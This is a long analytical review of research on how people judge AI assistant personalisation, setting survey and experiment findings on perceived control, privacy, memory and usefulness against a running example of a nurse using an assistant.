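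Kirk and colleagues tested this in a model that combined all three questions. For stated preferences, usefulness scored 3.3 points higher than autonomy. Compared with stated preferences, the gap was 9.7 points wider for chat history (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 13.2), 5.8 points wider for psychological traits and 4.3 points wider for physical reactions. For ratings and demographics, the extra gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Demographics therefore score low on autonomy but, unlike chat history, don't combine high expected usefulness with much lower expected control.

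### How much the active/passive distinction explains

For their main comparison, Kirk and colleagues averaged the three questions into one acceptability score. Active methods scored 74.2 and passive methods 52.5. On the autonomy question alone, they scored 71.6 and 49.2, so the gap is about the same on either measure.

The published confidence interval for the difference in acceptability, 20.8 to 22.7 points, is probably too narrow. The model treats a person's three ratings of the same method as separate evidence, but someone who finds the camera creepy will probably give it three low ratings for the same reason. The interval from the autonomy question alone, 20.8 to 24.0 points, avoids this problem and still leaves no real doubt that the gap exists among these participants.

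But the passive methods differ a great deal from one another. Chat history and physical reactions are 24 points apart on autonomy, slightly more than the 22-point gap between the average active method and the average passive one. Whether a method is active or passive accounts for about 12% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while which of the six methods it is accounts for about 20%. The active-passive distinction therefore explains some of the variation, but not why people would much rather have an assistant read their old conversations than watch their eyes.

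### Control, approval or comfort

Within participants, ratings of usefulness, comfort and compatibility with autonomy were strongly correlated (.80 to .85), so any two of them share roughly two-thirds of their variation. Participants who rated a method highly on one question tended to rate it highly on the others, so the autonomy slider may mostly have measured general approval.

Some of this overlap could come from the form of the questions. All three asked participants how far they agreed with a favourable statement. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and recommends making people choose between alternatives instead. This tendency would raise all the scores and make the three questions look more alike than they are. It would not by itself explain the ranking, because a person who agrees too readily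 will do so about all six methods, and the model's baseline for each person accounts for most of that.

Answering one question can also influence the answer to the next. In a 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 66% of people said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, compared with 81% of those who were first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Similarly, a PRISM-X participant who had just agreed that chat history would make the AI more useful may have felt somewhat inclined to give a consistent answer about control.

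Another weakness of the autonomy statement is that it asks about both control and autonomy. Pew Research Center calls such questions double-barrelled, and gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in President Obama to handle domestic and foreign policy. Someone who trusts him with only one of them has no good answer. Control and autonomy also differ, and people can have one without the other. The nurse kept her autonomy when she left the grocery shopping to an agent, although she gave up control over each item. With the "be gentle" setting she had forgotten, she kept control but lost autonomy. A participant thinking of cases like these could have answered about either word, and nobody can tell from the slider which one it was.

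Even so, the ratings must reflect more than general approval. If they didn't, the gap between usefulness and autonomy would be about the same for every method, but it is four times as large for chat history as for stated preferences. The strong correlations make this comparison more trustworthy, because a participant's general feeling about chat history affects both ratings and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

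Autonomy is much harder to separate from comfort. The averages for the two never differ by more than six points, and for psychological traits they are almost identical. The survey is therefore good evidence that people distinguish what a method would do for them from how they feel about it, but weak evidence that they distinguish feeling in control from feeling at ease. The largest difference is for ratings, which score 75.1 on comfort and 69.6 on autonomy. Perhaps the autonomy score is lower because some participants saw that a system learning from their choices has to guess the reasons for those choices, but Kirk and colleagues did not ask.

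### Passive methods that also use more sensitive information

Most of the passive methods in the survey also use more sensitive information than the active ones. Mental health, facial expressions and everything one has ever typed are more intimate than a preference for short answers. People who only disliked giving sensitive information to an AI company would rank the methods in much the same way, even if they didn't care whether they had supplied it deliberately. Sorting the six methods by both features shows this overlap.

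| | Information that people mostly share freely | Information that people mostly guard |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately supplied | Stated preferences, ratings | No method in the survey |
| Reused or inferred | Demographics | Chat history, psychological traits, physical reactions |

An example for the empty cell would be the nurse telling the assistant, "I get anxious at night, so keep your answers calm". This is an active method, and it reveals something about her mental health. Stated preferences could include such an instruction, but participants probably did not have one in mind, since the instructions they had written for Kirk and colleagues mostly concerned qualities of the AI, such as honesty, politeness and freedom from bias.

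Demographics come closest to a test of the two explanations, since most people give their age and education to strangers fairly often. If sensitivity alone explained the scores, demographics should score nearly as high as the active methods. On autonomy, however, they score 16 points below stated preferences and 12 below ratings. This supports the active/passive distinction only moderately, because participants also thought demographics much less useful, and people may mark a method down on everything if they think it amounts to stereotyping. Sensitivity is a plausible reason for the low scores of psychological traits and the camera, although a camera is also unfamiliar and continuously present.

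The sensitivity of information also depends on context. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) had 569 people judge short scenarios that systematically varied who received information and what the recipient did with it. Both factors strongly affected how well the use of sensitive information met people's expectations. Even respondents labelled "unconcerned" about privacy under a standard classification judged that the scenarios, on average, fell short of their expectations. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that survey questions that omit these details are highly ambiguous.

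The PRISM-X descriptions cover what the model learns from, but not who else might get the information. If one participant imagined an assistant adjusting its tone to their mood and another imagined an insurer buying a record of that mood, they were in effect rating different things.

People's comfort with personalisation may depend heavily on who uses the information. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users conclusions that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' comfort with the AI platform using these conclusions to improve its conversations averaged 3.75. Their comfort with others using the same conclusions averaged 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions on the user's behalf. On a scale of 0 to 100, the drop from the platform to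 advertisers is about 29 points, which is larger than the gap between active and passive methods in PRISM-X.

### Rating a method from a description

Participants might have been more wary of the three hypothetical methods (chat history, psychological traits and physical reactions) because they had not tried them. Lack of experience can't be the full explanation, because demographics were part of the experiment and scored no better on autonomy than chat history. Participants also tested the models blind, so they couldn't connect a good or bad conversation with the use of their age or gender.

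The 530 participants had experience of writing instructions and rating answers. Nearly two years earlier they had written down how an AI should behave, and after the conversations Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written and invited them to change it. 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, and 47% edited it, mostly lightly. Few software users get more control than that, which may have made stated preferences look especially good. A user who has never opened the instructions page might give them a lower score.

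The descriptions of the passive methods, by contrast, mention no controls. By the time of the survey, ChatGPT users could already turn memory off or use a temporary chat, but participants read only that the model would have access to all their conversations. If they took this literally, 58.3 is a score for chat history that users can't turn off. The wording may also have affected the scores. Pew Research Center found in 2005 that 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". The descriptions in PRISM-X are accurate, but they hint at who is in charge by saying that active methods learn from what "you wrote" or "you rated", whereas the camera "tracks" people.

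The autonomy scores also leave out what happens to the information later. Participants gave ratings an autonomy score 11 points higher than chat history, even though PRISM-X turned the ratings into soft tokens that users can't read, whereas users can open and correct a memory summary. Their scores were reasonable, since nobody had told them about the soft tokens. But the scores measure how much control people feel they have when they hand over information. A ranking by how much control they actually have over what the system concludes might well put a readable memory above ratings.

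People may also react differently once they see what an assistant has worked out about them. Monteiro and colleagues had each participant judge up to 12 conclusions, covering identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Participants picked half, and the software added the one it rated most sensitive among those left in each category. Average comfort across all 215 conclusions was 4.0 out of 5. That is about 75 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to PRISM-X participants' comfort with writing their own instructions and above their comfort with the use of chat history (62) or psychological traits (47).

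The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Eighteen people is a small sample, and people willing to upload their chat history to a research tool are unlikely to be the most guarded. They could also trace each conclusion to the messages behind it, which PRISM-X participants had no reason to expect. Despite the average, 14 of the 18 reported low comfort with at least one conclusion. For one woman, reading about her perseverance through caregiving and heavy coursework brought back the struggles of that time, and she was taken aback by how much she had told OpenAI. Someone rating "psychological characteristics" in the abstract has to guess whether the typical case will resemble hers or one of the many dull ones. PRISM-X participants may have thought mainly of the worst cases. If so, their scores would be a poor forecast of everyday comfort but a sensible view of the risk.

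### Who answered

The participants were the roughly 35% who returned from an earlier study of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They were born in 52 countries, but about three-quarters came from Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and only 14 came from Asia. Nobody reported living in India, Nigeria or Pakistan, three of the four countries whose ChatGPT users Zaman and Hoque studied. About 60% had a university degree, and almost a third used language models every day.

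Returning was voluntary, and people who dislike researchers keeping and reusing their answers were presumably less likely to come back, so the scores may be higher than the general public would give. This is less likely to have affected the ranking, because every participant rated every method, and a generally trusting sample would rate all six higher. But the ranking may not hold everywhere. Where people fear that officials will read their conversations, for example, chat history might fall well below demographics.

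### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study could draw on earlier research. Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015), in *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, compared how people respond to personalised advertising when a company gathers the data openly and when it gathers the data covertly. This comparison isolates how the company obtains information. Martin and Nissenbaum provide a method for varying several features of a scenario independently to estimate the effect of each.

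Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, did something similar with working software. "Autonomy" in their title means the agent's independence. They assigned each of 450 people to one of nine versions of an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The versions combined three levels of access to personal information with three rules about when the agent had to ask before sending a message.

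Zhang and colleagues measured perceived control, perceived usefulness and perceived disclosure of sensitive information separately. An agent that asked only when it detected a privacy risk raised perceived control by 0.48 points on their scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84) compared with one that always asked. The effects on the other two measures were not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that a questionnaire can detect a change in perceived control that isn't simply a change in overall approval. But all the participants had typed in their information for the study, so the experiment can't show whether it matters how a system gets that information.

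Researchers could take a single fact, such as that the nurse is vegetarian, and vary how the assistant learned it: she writes it in her settings, the assistant picks it up from a remark about lunch, or it infers it from the recipes she asks for. They could then repeat this with the fact that she gets anxious at night. If the route matters, the version in which she wrote it herself should score highest for control with both facts. If sensitivity matters, her diet should score higher than her anxiety however the assistant found out. The two might also interact, for example if people don't mind an assistant noticing what they eat but want to tell it about their mental health themselves.

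Everyone should see the same reply from the assistant, so that differences in usefulness can't account for the results. The descriptions should specify who receives the information and whether the user can see and delete it. Separate questions could replace the double-barrelled one, asking whether people could tell what the assistant had used, whether they could have stopped it, and whether the reply helped them do what they themselves wanted.

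If ratings varied as much as they did in PRISM-X, such a study would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions that everybody rated, and about 500 for an interaction of the same size. However, people who see several versions may guess what the researchers are comparing and answer accordingly. Showing each person only one version, as Zhang and colleagues did, would avoid this but require about 460 people per version to detect the same five-point difference.

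## What makes people feel in control of personalisation?

PRISM-X participants expected written instructions to leave them more in control than an assistant that reads their old chats, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. Perceived control, the control a person reports having, might come from supplying the information oneself, seeing what the system has inferred, or being able to correct it. It might also depend on how sensitive those inferences are, or how much work it takes to keep that control.

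Researchers asked similar questions before today's assistants existed. *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010), an article from Penn State University, describes two studies in which S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe distinguished customisation, which users do themselves, from personalisation, which the system does for them. These correspond roughly to active and passive methods. Privacy concerns limited how much both expert and less expert users used either. In *What drives customization?*, Marathe and Sundar (2011) then asked whether people who change fonts, phone skins and privacy settings want a feeling of control or an interface that reflects who they are. These motives are hard to separate, since someone proud of the assistant she set up may say she controls it when she mainly means that it feels like her own.

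Sankaran and Markopoulos (2021) studied how people perceive their own autonomy when using intelligent technologies in *It's like a puppet master*. With two colleagues, they also surveyed 328 people about fictional versions of everyday apps in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (2021). Participants felt less autonomous with social media, perhaps because it touches on their identity. With navigation apps, they felt more autonomous when the app explained its choice. These results suggest that people's sense of control depends partly on how sensitive the subject is and partly on whether they can see why the app made its choice.

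### Supplying the input oneself

The nurse wrote "Keep it short" herself, so it would be natural for her to feel in charge of an assistant that follows it. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, collected written answers from 169 people in the United States and Britain who had given an assistant lasting instructions or built a character of their own. Many described a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership. One was excited to build "something that is mine from the ground up", and another compared the result to watching one's children do well at school. Some had control in mind from the start, including one who made the assistant less friendly "so I feel a bit more in control" and others who refused to let it help write its own instructions because they did not want it to influence them.

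These accounts can't show that writing instructions made people feel in control. Everyone in the study had customised an assistant, so there was no comparison group, and people who like to be in charge are probably more likely to write instructions. The questionnaire was also likely to produce favourable answers, because it included a question about the best part of being able to customise an AI, but none of the 11 questions in the paper is about the worst part.

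Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which users feel that they are shaping the assistant while the company still determines much of what it does. One participant tried to stop the assistant's flattery and found the model "quite resistant to my instructions". Another told the assistant to check its answers two or three times against credible sources. Users can easily spot flattery, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the instruction to check sources has worked. A sense of ownership may even make people less critical. Skjuve and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had customised an AI felt that it was more their own and forgave its mistakes more readily.

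Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, compared ways of supplying input more directly. They gave 14 people four chatbots, each for a different task, such as buying a friend jewellery or planning a trip to Paris. The baseline chatbot responded only to what participants typed. The other three also used activation steering, a technique that changes the numbers inside a model while it works out a reply:

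new internal state = old internal state + strength × direction

The direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes answers towards a quality such as luxury. Its strength ranged from −100, the strongest push towards budget options, to 100, an equally strong push towards luxury.

The three steered chatbots set this strength in different ways. In the first, participants moved a slider. In the second, they chose between pairs of answers until the two answers became very similar, a process one participant compared to an eye test. The third learned from ordinary conversation. When a message sounded dissatisfied, the chatbot shifted the strength in the direction the person seemed to want and displayed the new value.

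Setting a value by hand does not seem to be what makes people feel in control. Participants rated the slider about the same as the baseline for perceived control, even though it came closest to the preferences they had recorded beforehand. It missed by 28 points on average, compared with 41 for the paired choices and 50 for the conversational method, which is unsurprising because participants set it themselves. Perhaps they already felt that typing a request gave them control, so the slider added little.

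Participants also disagreed about which chatbot they would be most likely to use again. Six rated the slider highest, five the conversational method and three the paired choices. They felt more in control with their own favourite, "regardless of if it is actually true", as Bo and colleagues put it. Five people favoured the conversational method even though its final setting matched the direction of the user's recorded preference only 57% of the time, little better than chance.

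This looks like the problem with the PRISM-X ratings, where people who liked a method tended to rate it highly on everything. The comparison exaggerates the effect, however, because it sets each person's top-rated chatbot against a baseline that was nobody's favourite. Everyone also used the baseline first, and an experiment with 14 people can detect only large differences. Supplying the input oneself may still make a difference, but some people evidently feel in control without doing so, as long as they like how the system behaves.

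### Seeing what the system has concluded

People can hardly object to conclusions they can't see. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 18 ChatGPT users saw such conclusions through a tool that extracted facts from a person's messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond them. For example, it might conclude from a request for help with a sick-leave note that someone feels under pressure to work while ill. Participants rated each conclusion for comfort, accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness and surprise.

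Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions if the conclusions were also surprising. Comfort averaged 4.8 out of 5 for the 82 conclusions that participants rated lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise, 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 1.7 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. In a statistical model that included both ratings, each independently predicted lower comfort. When a conclusion was both intrusive and surprising, people objected more to how the system could have obtained the information than to the information itself. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when the tool suggested that she might be socially isolated.

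This could be a reason to show people an assistant's conclusions before it acts on them. If the nurse has read "responds well to reassurance" in her memory summary, a soothing answer in November will be less of a shock. But seeing the conclusions may itself be a shock. Each participant saw the tool only once, so the study can't show whether people get used to it. Most of them took it well. Afterwards, they averaged 4.3 out of 5 for feeling "interested" and 1.7 for "upset", and one compared the tool to a journal.

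Showing people what an assistant has inferred about them doesn't always help. Bo and colleagues' chatbot displayed its estimate as a figure such as "35% budget". One participant liked watching the model adjust, another felt judged, and a third found the figure overwhelming and ignored it. The chatbot gave no reason for its estimate, whereas Monteiro and colleagues' participants could look up the messages behind a conclusion and work out what had gone wrong. In one case, the tool had treated a detail from a job advertisement that someone pasted into a chat as a fact about that person. Similarly, if the nurse pasted in a leaflet about diabetes to simplify it for a patient, and her profile then said she was diabetic, a link to that message would let her see why.

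Monteiro and colleagues, however, measured comfort, not perceived control. The two were closely related in PRISM-X, but someone can be comfortable with a conclusion they can't change.

### Being able to correct it

The same 18 people were clear about how they wanted to handle conclusions they disliked. After the tool inferred a habit from a single request, one wanted simply to reply "chat, you're wrong". A participant in Bo and colleagues' study also wanted to be able to stop a false inference "in its tracks".

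Participants also had problems with some of the accurate conclusions. Of the 215 conclusions they rated, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 were accurate but still uncomfortable. They also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate conclusions were of no use to the system. A button marked "this is wrong" would not help with accurate conclusions that were uncomfortable or useless. For accurate conclusions, participants wanted to restrict who could use them and for what, or to let them expire once a task was over. They also wanted the company to ask before sharing conclusions with anyone else.

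The nurse could use these controls to correct "has diabetes", let "has a sore back" expire after a few weeks, and keep "gets anxious at night" away from advertisers and out of the answers to her questions about promotion.

It also matters whether a correction changes what the assistant has stored about the user or only its next reply. In Bo and colleagues' study, one man's paired choices gave him a strong budget setting of −75. He then repeatedly asked for more expensive things, including diamond studs and designer jewellery. His typed requests could push individual replies towards luxury, but the setting did not change. Another participant complained that the settings felt "sort of locked" after the paired choices.

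This is stronger evidence that people want to correct systems than that correcting them makes people feel in control. Monteiro and colleagues' participants described and sketched the controls they would like, but did not use them. Testing the second claim would require an experiment in which two groups use the same assistant and can see its conclusions about them, but only one group can edit those conclusions. It should also include people who never make a correction, because knowing that they could might be enough to change how they feel.

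### How sensitive the conclusion is

Some of the accurate conclusions that made people uncomfortable were plainly sensitive. One concerned legal records and gender identity, and the participant mentioned the political climate. Another revealed details of unpublished research. Participants were also less comfortable with the AI platform using conclusions about their relationships than about their interests, with average comfort ratings of 3.1 and 4.2 out of 5.

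When participants explained why a true conclusion went too far, only five of the 18 mentioned sensitivity. Nine couldn't see why the system needed the information, and 12 said it came from a part of their life they didn't use the assistant for. One man who used ChatGPT mainly for work thought it didn't need to remember anything about his family, however harmless.

These rough counts suggest that to solve the problem, a company would need to know what the person was trying to do when they mentioned something, as well as which subjects are sensitive.

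### How much work control takes

A company could ask the user about each case, but answering takes effort, and people disagree about which kinds of effort are worthwhile. One of Bo and colleagues' participants liked the slider because it spared her from typing the same request repeatedly. Another found typing easiest because he could "dump my thoughts" and leave the rest to the model. One person described the paired choices as "doubling my effort", while others liked finishing that work before the conversation started.

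Written instructions take more work than they seem to, because people often revise them after finishing. About 70% of Skjuve and colleagues' participants had done so. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to approve each action that an outside service took based on a conclusion, but the researchers warn that giving permission for everything could become an unmanageable burden. If so, an assistant might make people feel more in control by asking them less often.

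### An agent that asks only when it detects a risk

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 450 people in the United States tested this idea and also varied how sensitive the information was. Participants first typed in some ordinary facts and three things they would not want the others in the conversation to know, such as a therapist's appointment on Wednesday for a work meeting, or a credit card debt for a family trip. The agent, which had not been told to keep anything private, then wrote five messages for them in a simulated chat with either two colleagues or an aunt and a cousin.

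A third of the participants had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. For another third, the agent sent each message automatically unless a separate language model detected something sensitive, in which case the agent waited for approval. The remaining third could only watch. Zhang and colleagues also varied what the agent knew: everything, only what the person had not marked as private, or nothing. Each combination had 50 people.

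When agents knew everything, selective asking raised perceived control by 0.48 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and push responsibility onto them. That is plausible for an agent that works all day, but it fits the rest of their data poorly. People were most likely to feel in control (86% did) when they approved every message from an agent that had nothing private to reveal. They had just as many messages to approve, and there were only five.

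The private information seems to have mattered more than the effort. Among people who approved every message, withholding only private information from the agent raised perceived control by 0.66 points, and withholding all personal information raised it by 0.67. Letting the agent use ordinary facts therefore barely reduced perceived control. Selective asking made up for most of the control lost when the agent used private information.

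This is stronger evidence for the role of sensitivity than the interviews provide, because Zhang and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random. But every agent that had access to the private items also put at least one of them in a message, so the experiment can't separate people's discomfort at what the agent had access to from their discomfort at what it was about to send their aunt.

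### From perceived control to concern and trust

People whose agent asked selectively were also less concerned about privacy and trusted the agent more. To find out whether perceived control explained this, Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the different routes by which it might have come about. The route through perceived control has two steps. Selective asking raised perceived control by 0.48 points, and each additional point of perceived control went with 0.48 points less concern on a seven-point scale. (The two numbers are the same by coincidence.) Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that runs through perceived control:

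0.48 × (−0.48) = −0.23

The same calculation gives a gain of 0.20 points in trust and 0.21 in willingness to use the agent again. All three confidence intervals only just exclude zero, with the interval for concern running from −0.46 to −0.01.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two other routes: whether people noticed sensitive information and how useful they found the agent. Neither produced a clear effect, so they conclude that selective asking worked exclusively through perceived control. Their own figures make this doubtful. The effect on concern that none of the three routes explains was −0.65, nearly three times as large as the part that runs through perceived control, although its interval just includes zero (−1.32 to 0.02). When they left out everyone who had experienced a detector error, it grew to −1.19 and its interval excluded zero. Something else probably reassured people as well,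 perhaps seeing that the system was looking out for them.

The evidence for the second step is also weaker than for the first. Zhang and colleagues randomised how often each agent asked, but they could not randomise how much control each person felt. Participants reported control, concern and trust in the same questionnaire, minutes after using the agent, and someone who simply liked it may have answered favourably on all three.

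### Noticing a leak and stopping it

The results so far are about how people felt. Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether participants noticed when the agent included private information in a message, and whether they removed it. The figures below are for the 150 people whose agent knew everything.

| When the agent asked | Noticed a leak | Noticed one and removed something | Had a leak that the detector missed |
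|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the detector found something sensitive | 34 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Every time | 31 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Never | 29 of 50 | Not possible | 20 of 50 |

All 150 participants had at least one leak to notice, but 56 (37%) noticed none, even though they had marked the leaked information as private a few minutes earlier. A chance to review messages is of limited use to someone who reads "I have a therapist's appointment on Wednesday" and doesn't notice the leak.

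In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of people who were asked selectively noticed a leak, compared with 62% of those who approved every message. The paper says selective asking helped people identify leaks, but the difference is only three people. Its estimate of the true difference ranges from 13 percentage points in favour of asking every time to 24 in favour of asking selectively. The people who approved every message did slightly better at removing something, by 30 to 28. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that selective asking made people better at protecting themselves.

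The last column shows one way selective asking left people worse off. When the detector missed a leak, the agent sent the message without asking, whereas people who approved every message could still catch it. As a result, 21 of the 50 people in the selective-asking group had no chance to stop at least one message that contained something private. Yet their perceived control was higher, on average, than that of the group that approved every message, even though they were less able to stop the system, which is one part of effective control.

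Participants may not have known that the detector was missing leaks, because it was right often enough to seem dependable and gave no sign when it missed one. Zhang and colleagues also replaced 11 participants for whom it had missed a leak without ever giving a correct warning, so everyone left in the selective group had seen it work at least once. Users of a real product might never see a correct warning.

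Better detectors would narrow this gap. The one in the experiment, GPT-4o, missed 61 of the 377 leaks in participants' messages and raised only three false alarms. On the same messages, GPT-5.5 missed seven but raised 106 false alarms, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 and raised 27. The experiment produced too few false alarms to show how they affect perceived control. With enough of them, an agent meant to ask selectively would ask nearly every time.

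### Control that leads people to disclose more

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had shared their private information before they met the agent. Outside an experiment, people choose what to tell an assistant, and feeling in control may lead them to reveal more. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compared this effect to that of seat belts, which save fewer lives than they could because people who wear them tend to drive more recklessly.

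In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions about themselves for what they believed would be a new campus website. The researchers told half of them that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random. The second group's answers were less likely to be published, but that group answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

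Brandimarte and colleagues attribute this to a loss of control. Students who knew the site would publish their answers could decide exactly what to reveal, while the others had to leave part of that decision to a lottery. In a second experiment, with 200 students, those facing the lottery did report less control. Students facing the lottery on a site only students could see also worried more about their privacy than students who knew their answers would be published on a site teachers could see too.

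However, the lottery made the outcome uncertain as well as changing people's control, and people may be wary of uncertainty itself. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) concludes from an online field experiment that uncertainty about risk explains much of the apparent conflict between people's concern for privacy and their willingness to share information.

The third experiment avoids this difficulty because it involved no lottery. Brandimarte and colleagues asked 134 students ten questions about topics such as stealing, lying and drugs, and said they planned to publish the answers anonymously in a research bulletin. Some students read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others could tick a single box to allow publication of all their answers, and still others had a separate box for each question. If students left a box empty, the researchers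 would not publish the answers it covered.

Everyone who had the single box ticked it. Everyone in another group with the same box also ticked it, and agreed to the publication of their age, gender and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify. Students with boxes let the researchers publish more answers than those without, and the increase was largest when every question had its own box. Students with boxes also reported less concern about privacy.

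The boxes gave students a real choice that the first group lacked, because they could answer a question and still keep the answer out of the bulletin. But students did not control who would read the bulletin or what those people would do with it. Brandimarte and colleagues distinguish control over the release of information from control over access to it and over its use, and argue that people pay most attention to release because that is the decision they are asked to make. Use deserves more attention, since most of the harm would come from it.

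People can also reasonably disclose more when they have more control, just as drivers can reasonably go a little faster with good brakes. Brandimarte and colleagues accept that no objective standard exists for how much their students should have revealed. The evidence that the students misjudged the risk comes from cases where perceived and actual risk moved in opposite directions, as when students facing the lottery became more guarded although they had less to fear.

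The participants were students at one university filling in surveys years before ChatGPT existed, and an assistant, unlike a survey, gives people something useful in return for what they tell it. But a memory page where the nurse can delete any entry gives her much the same kind of control as the boxes gave the students. Even if she seldom opens the page, she might tell the assistant at one in the morning how anxious she is because she knows she can delete the note after breakfast. By then the assistant may already have used it to answer her question about the ward manager's job.

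## How do people trade control against usefulness, and who weighs it differently?

When the nurse tells her assistant how anxious she gets at night, she loses some control over what happens to that information, and in return its answers may fit her better. Another nurse might refuse this trade, or accept it for recipes but not for career advice. PRISM-X participants rated chat history much higher on usefulness than on control, but they did not have to give up one to get the other when making those ratings.

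People had mixed feelings about trading control for usefulness before today's assistants existed. In 2019, large majorities of internet users in Germany, Britain and the United States accepted personalised recommendations for shopping and entertainment, but most objected to websites recording their browsing and search history. Depending on the country, between 64% and 75% of people found personalised services more acceptable than the use of the personal information or data behind them. Some may have valued both privacy and personalisation and known that the two conflict. Others may not have realised that the services need the data, so they weren't weighing one against the other.

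### What people want personalised

In the spring of 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared what people want from chatbots with what their own chatbots do (*Personalization Double Binds*). For the first half of the project, they surveyed 1,200 Americans, 300 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 of 60 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, and ticked those for which they would want "automated personalization". The survey explained this as customisation that the user had not asked for in the question, based on what the chatbot already knew or had inferred.

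People most often wanted personalised answers about what to make for dinner (66%) and how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%). At the other end, only 21% wanted personalised help with writing a short piece of Python code. People wanted personalisation more for subjective questions (48%) than for objective ones (34%), and more for travel and employment than for technology and law.

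People seem to have considered whether a good answer would differ from one person to the next. The sensitivity of the subject doesn't explain this ranking, since therapy approaches for managing anxiety came close to the top at 57%, well above the symptoms of high blood pressure at 31%. But even for dinner, a third left the box empty.

People also disagreed about where the limits should be. When Wang and colleagues asked participants to write an instruction telling a chatbot when to personalise, 22% wanted it not to personalise work topics and 9% wanted it to personalise only those, so no default could suit both groups. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found similar variety in the instructions written by the 1,500 people from whom PRISM-X later drew its participants. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and those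 who did meant different things by it, from cited sources to unpopular opinions. Many also distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request. The nurse, for example, might want the assistant to consider her diet in every recipe, but her anxiety only when she raises it.

For each question they had ticked, participants in Wang and colleagues' study also chose which characteristics the chatbot should consider, such as race, gender, age, occupation or communication preferences. Their choices depended on the subject. For instance, 37% wanted film recommendations to reflect their gender, and 25% wanted haircut suggestions to reflect their race.

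### What their own chatbots did

For the second half, Wang and colleagues recruited 800 people who used ChatGPT or Gemini, again in equal groups by race and gender. Participants switched personalisation on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. This is a much better test than inventing a user, as researchers usually do. When Wang and colleagues added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. In the field study, only one of 400 ChatGPT users got that recommendation, although half of them were Black.

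Most comparisons between Black and White users, or between women and men, showed no clear difference. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to women and men, but film recommendations hardly varied by gender and haircut suggestions hardly varied by race, although some people wanted them to. Of the 387 ChatGPT users who got usable dinner suggestions, 378 were offered both Italian and Mexican food, and only four were offered Ethiopian.

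Gemini also recommended different credit cards and Californian neighbourhoods to women and men. The cards it recommended to women had slightly lower annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly lower incomes. Few people would call this a useful adaptation, and a woman who saw only her own list could not notice the difference.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that chatbots generally personalise more than people want, with cuisines and dating apps as exceptions. This conclusion is less convincing because they counted a recommendation as personalised if it fell outside the five most common answers to the question, and language models often give different answers to the same question by chance. A chatbot that picked five films at random from a list of 100 would score about 95% on this measure without using any information about the user. The comparisons by race and gender avoid this problem,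 because chance affects both groups alike.

The experience seems to have put many participants off. After looking at their saved memories, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use the memory feature in future, but by the end of the study only 26% chose to keep personalisation on. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that experience changes minds more than information does. Some of the drop probably comes from the questions. The first asked whether people would use memory. The last asked whether they wanted instructions for turning personalisation off, and two of its three answers meant turning it off. Some participants had also switched it on only because the study required it. Wording probably doesn't explain all of the 65-point fall, but nobody can say how much of it was a change of mind.

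All this describes the chatbots of early 2025. ChatGPT's memory now draws on far more of what users have told it, so its answers may now vary more between groups.

### The double bind

Wang and colleagues' main finding is about who wants personalisation and who fears it. They borrow the idea of a double bind from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who applies it to situations where members of an oppressed group contribute to that oppression whatever they choose. A Black user may get stereotyped answers with personalisation on and answers designed for somebody else with it off.

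The first two rows of the table are about race in the columns for Black and White people, and about gender in the columns for women and men.

| | Black people | White people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions to personalise by race or gender | 16.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| Worry about being stereotyped by race or gender (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Worry about overly generic answers (0–10) | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

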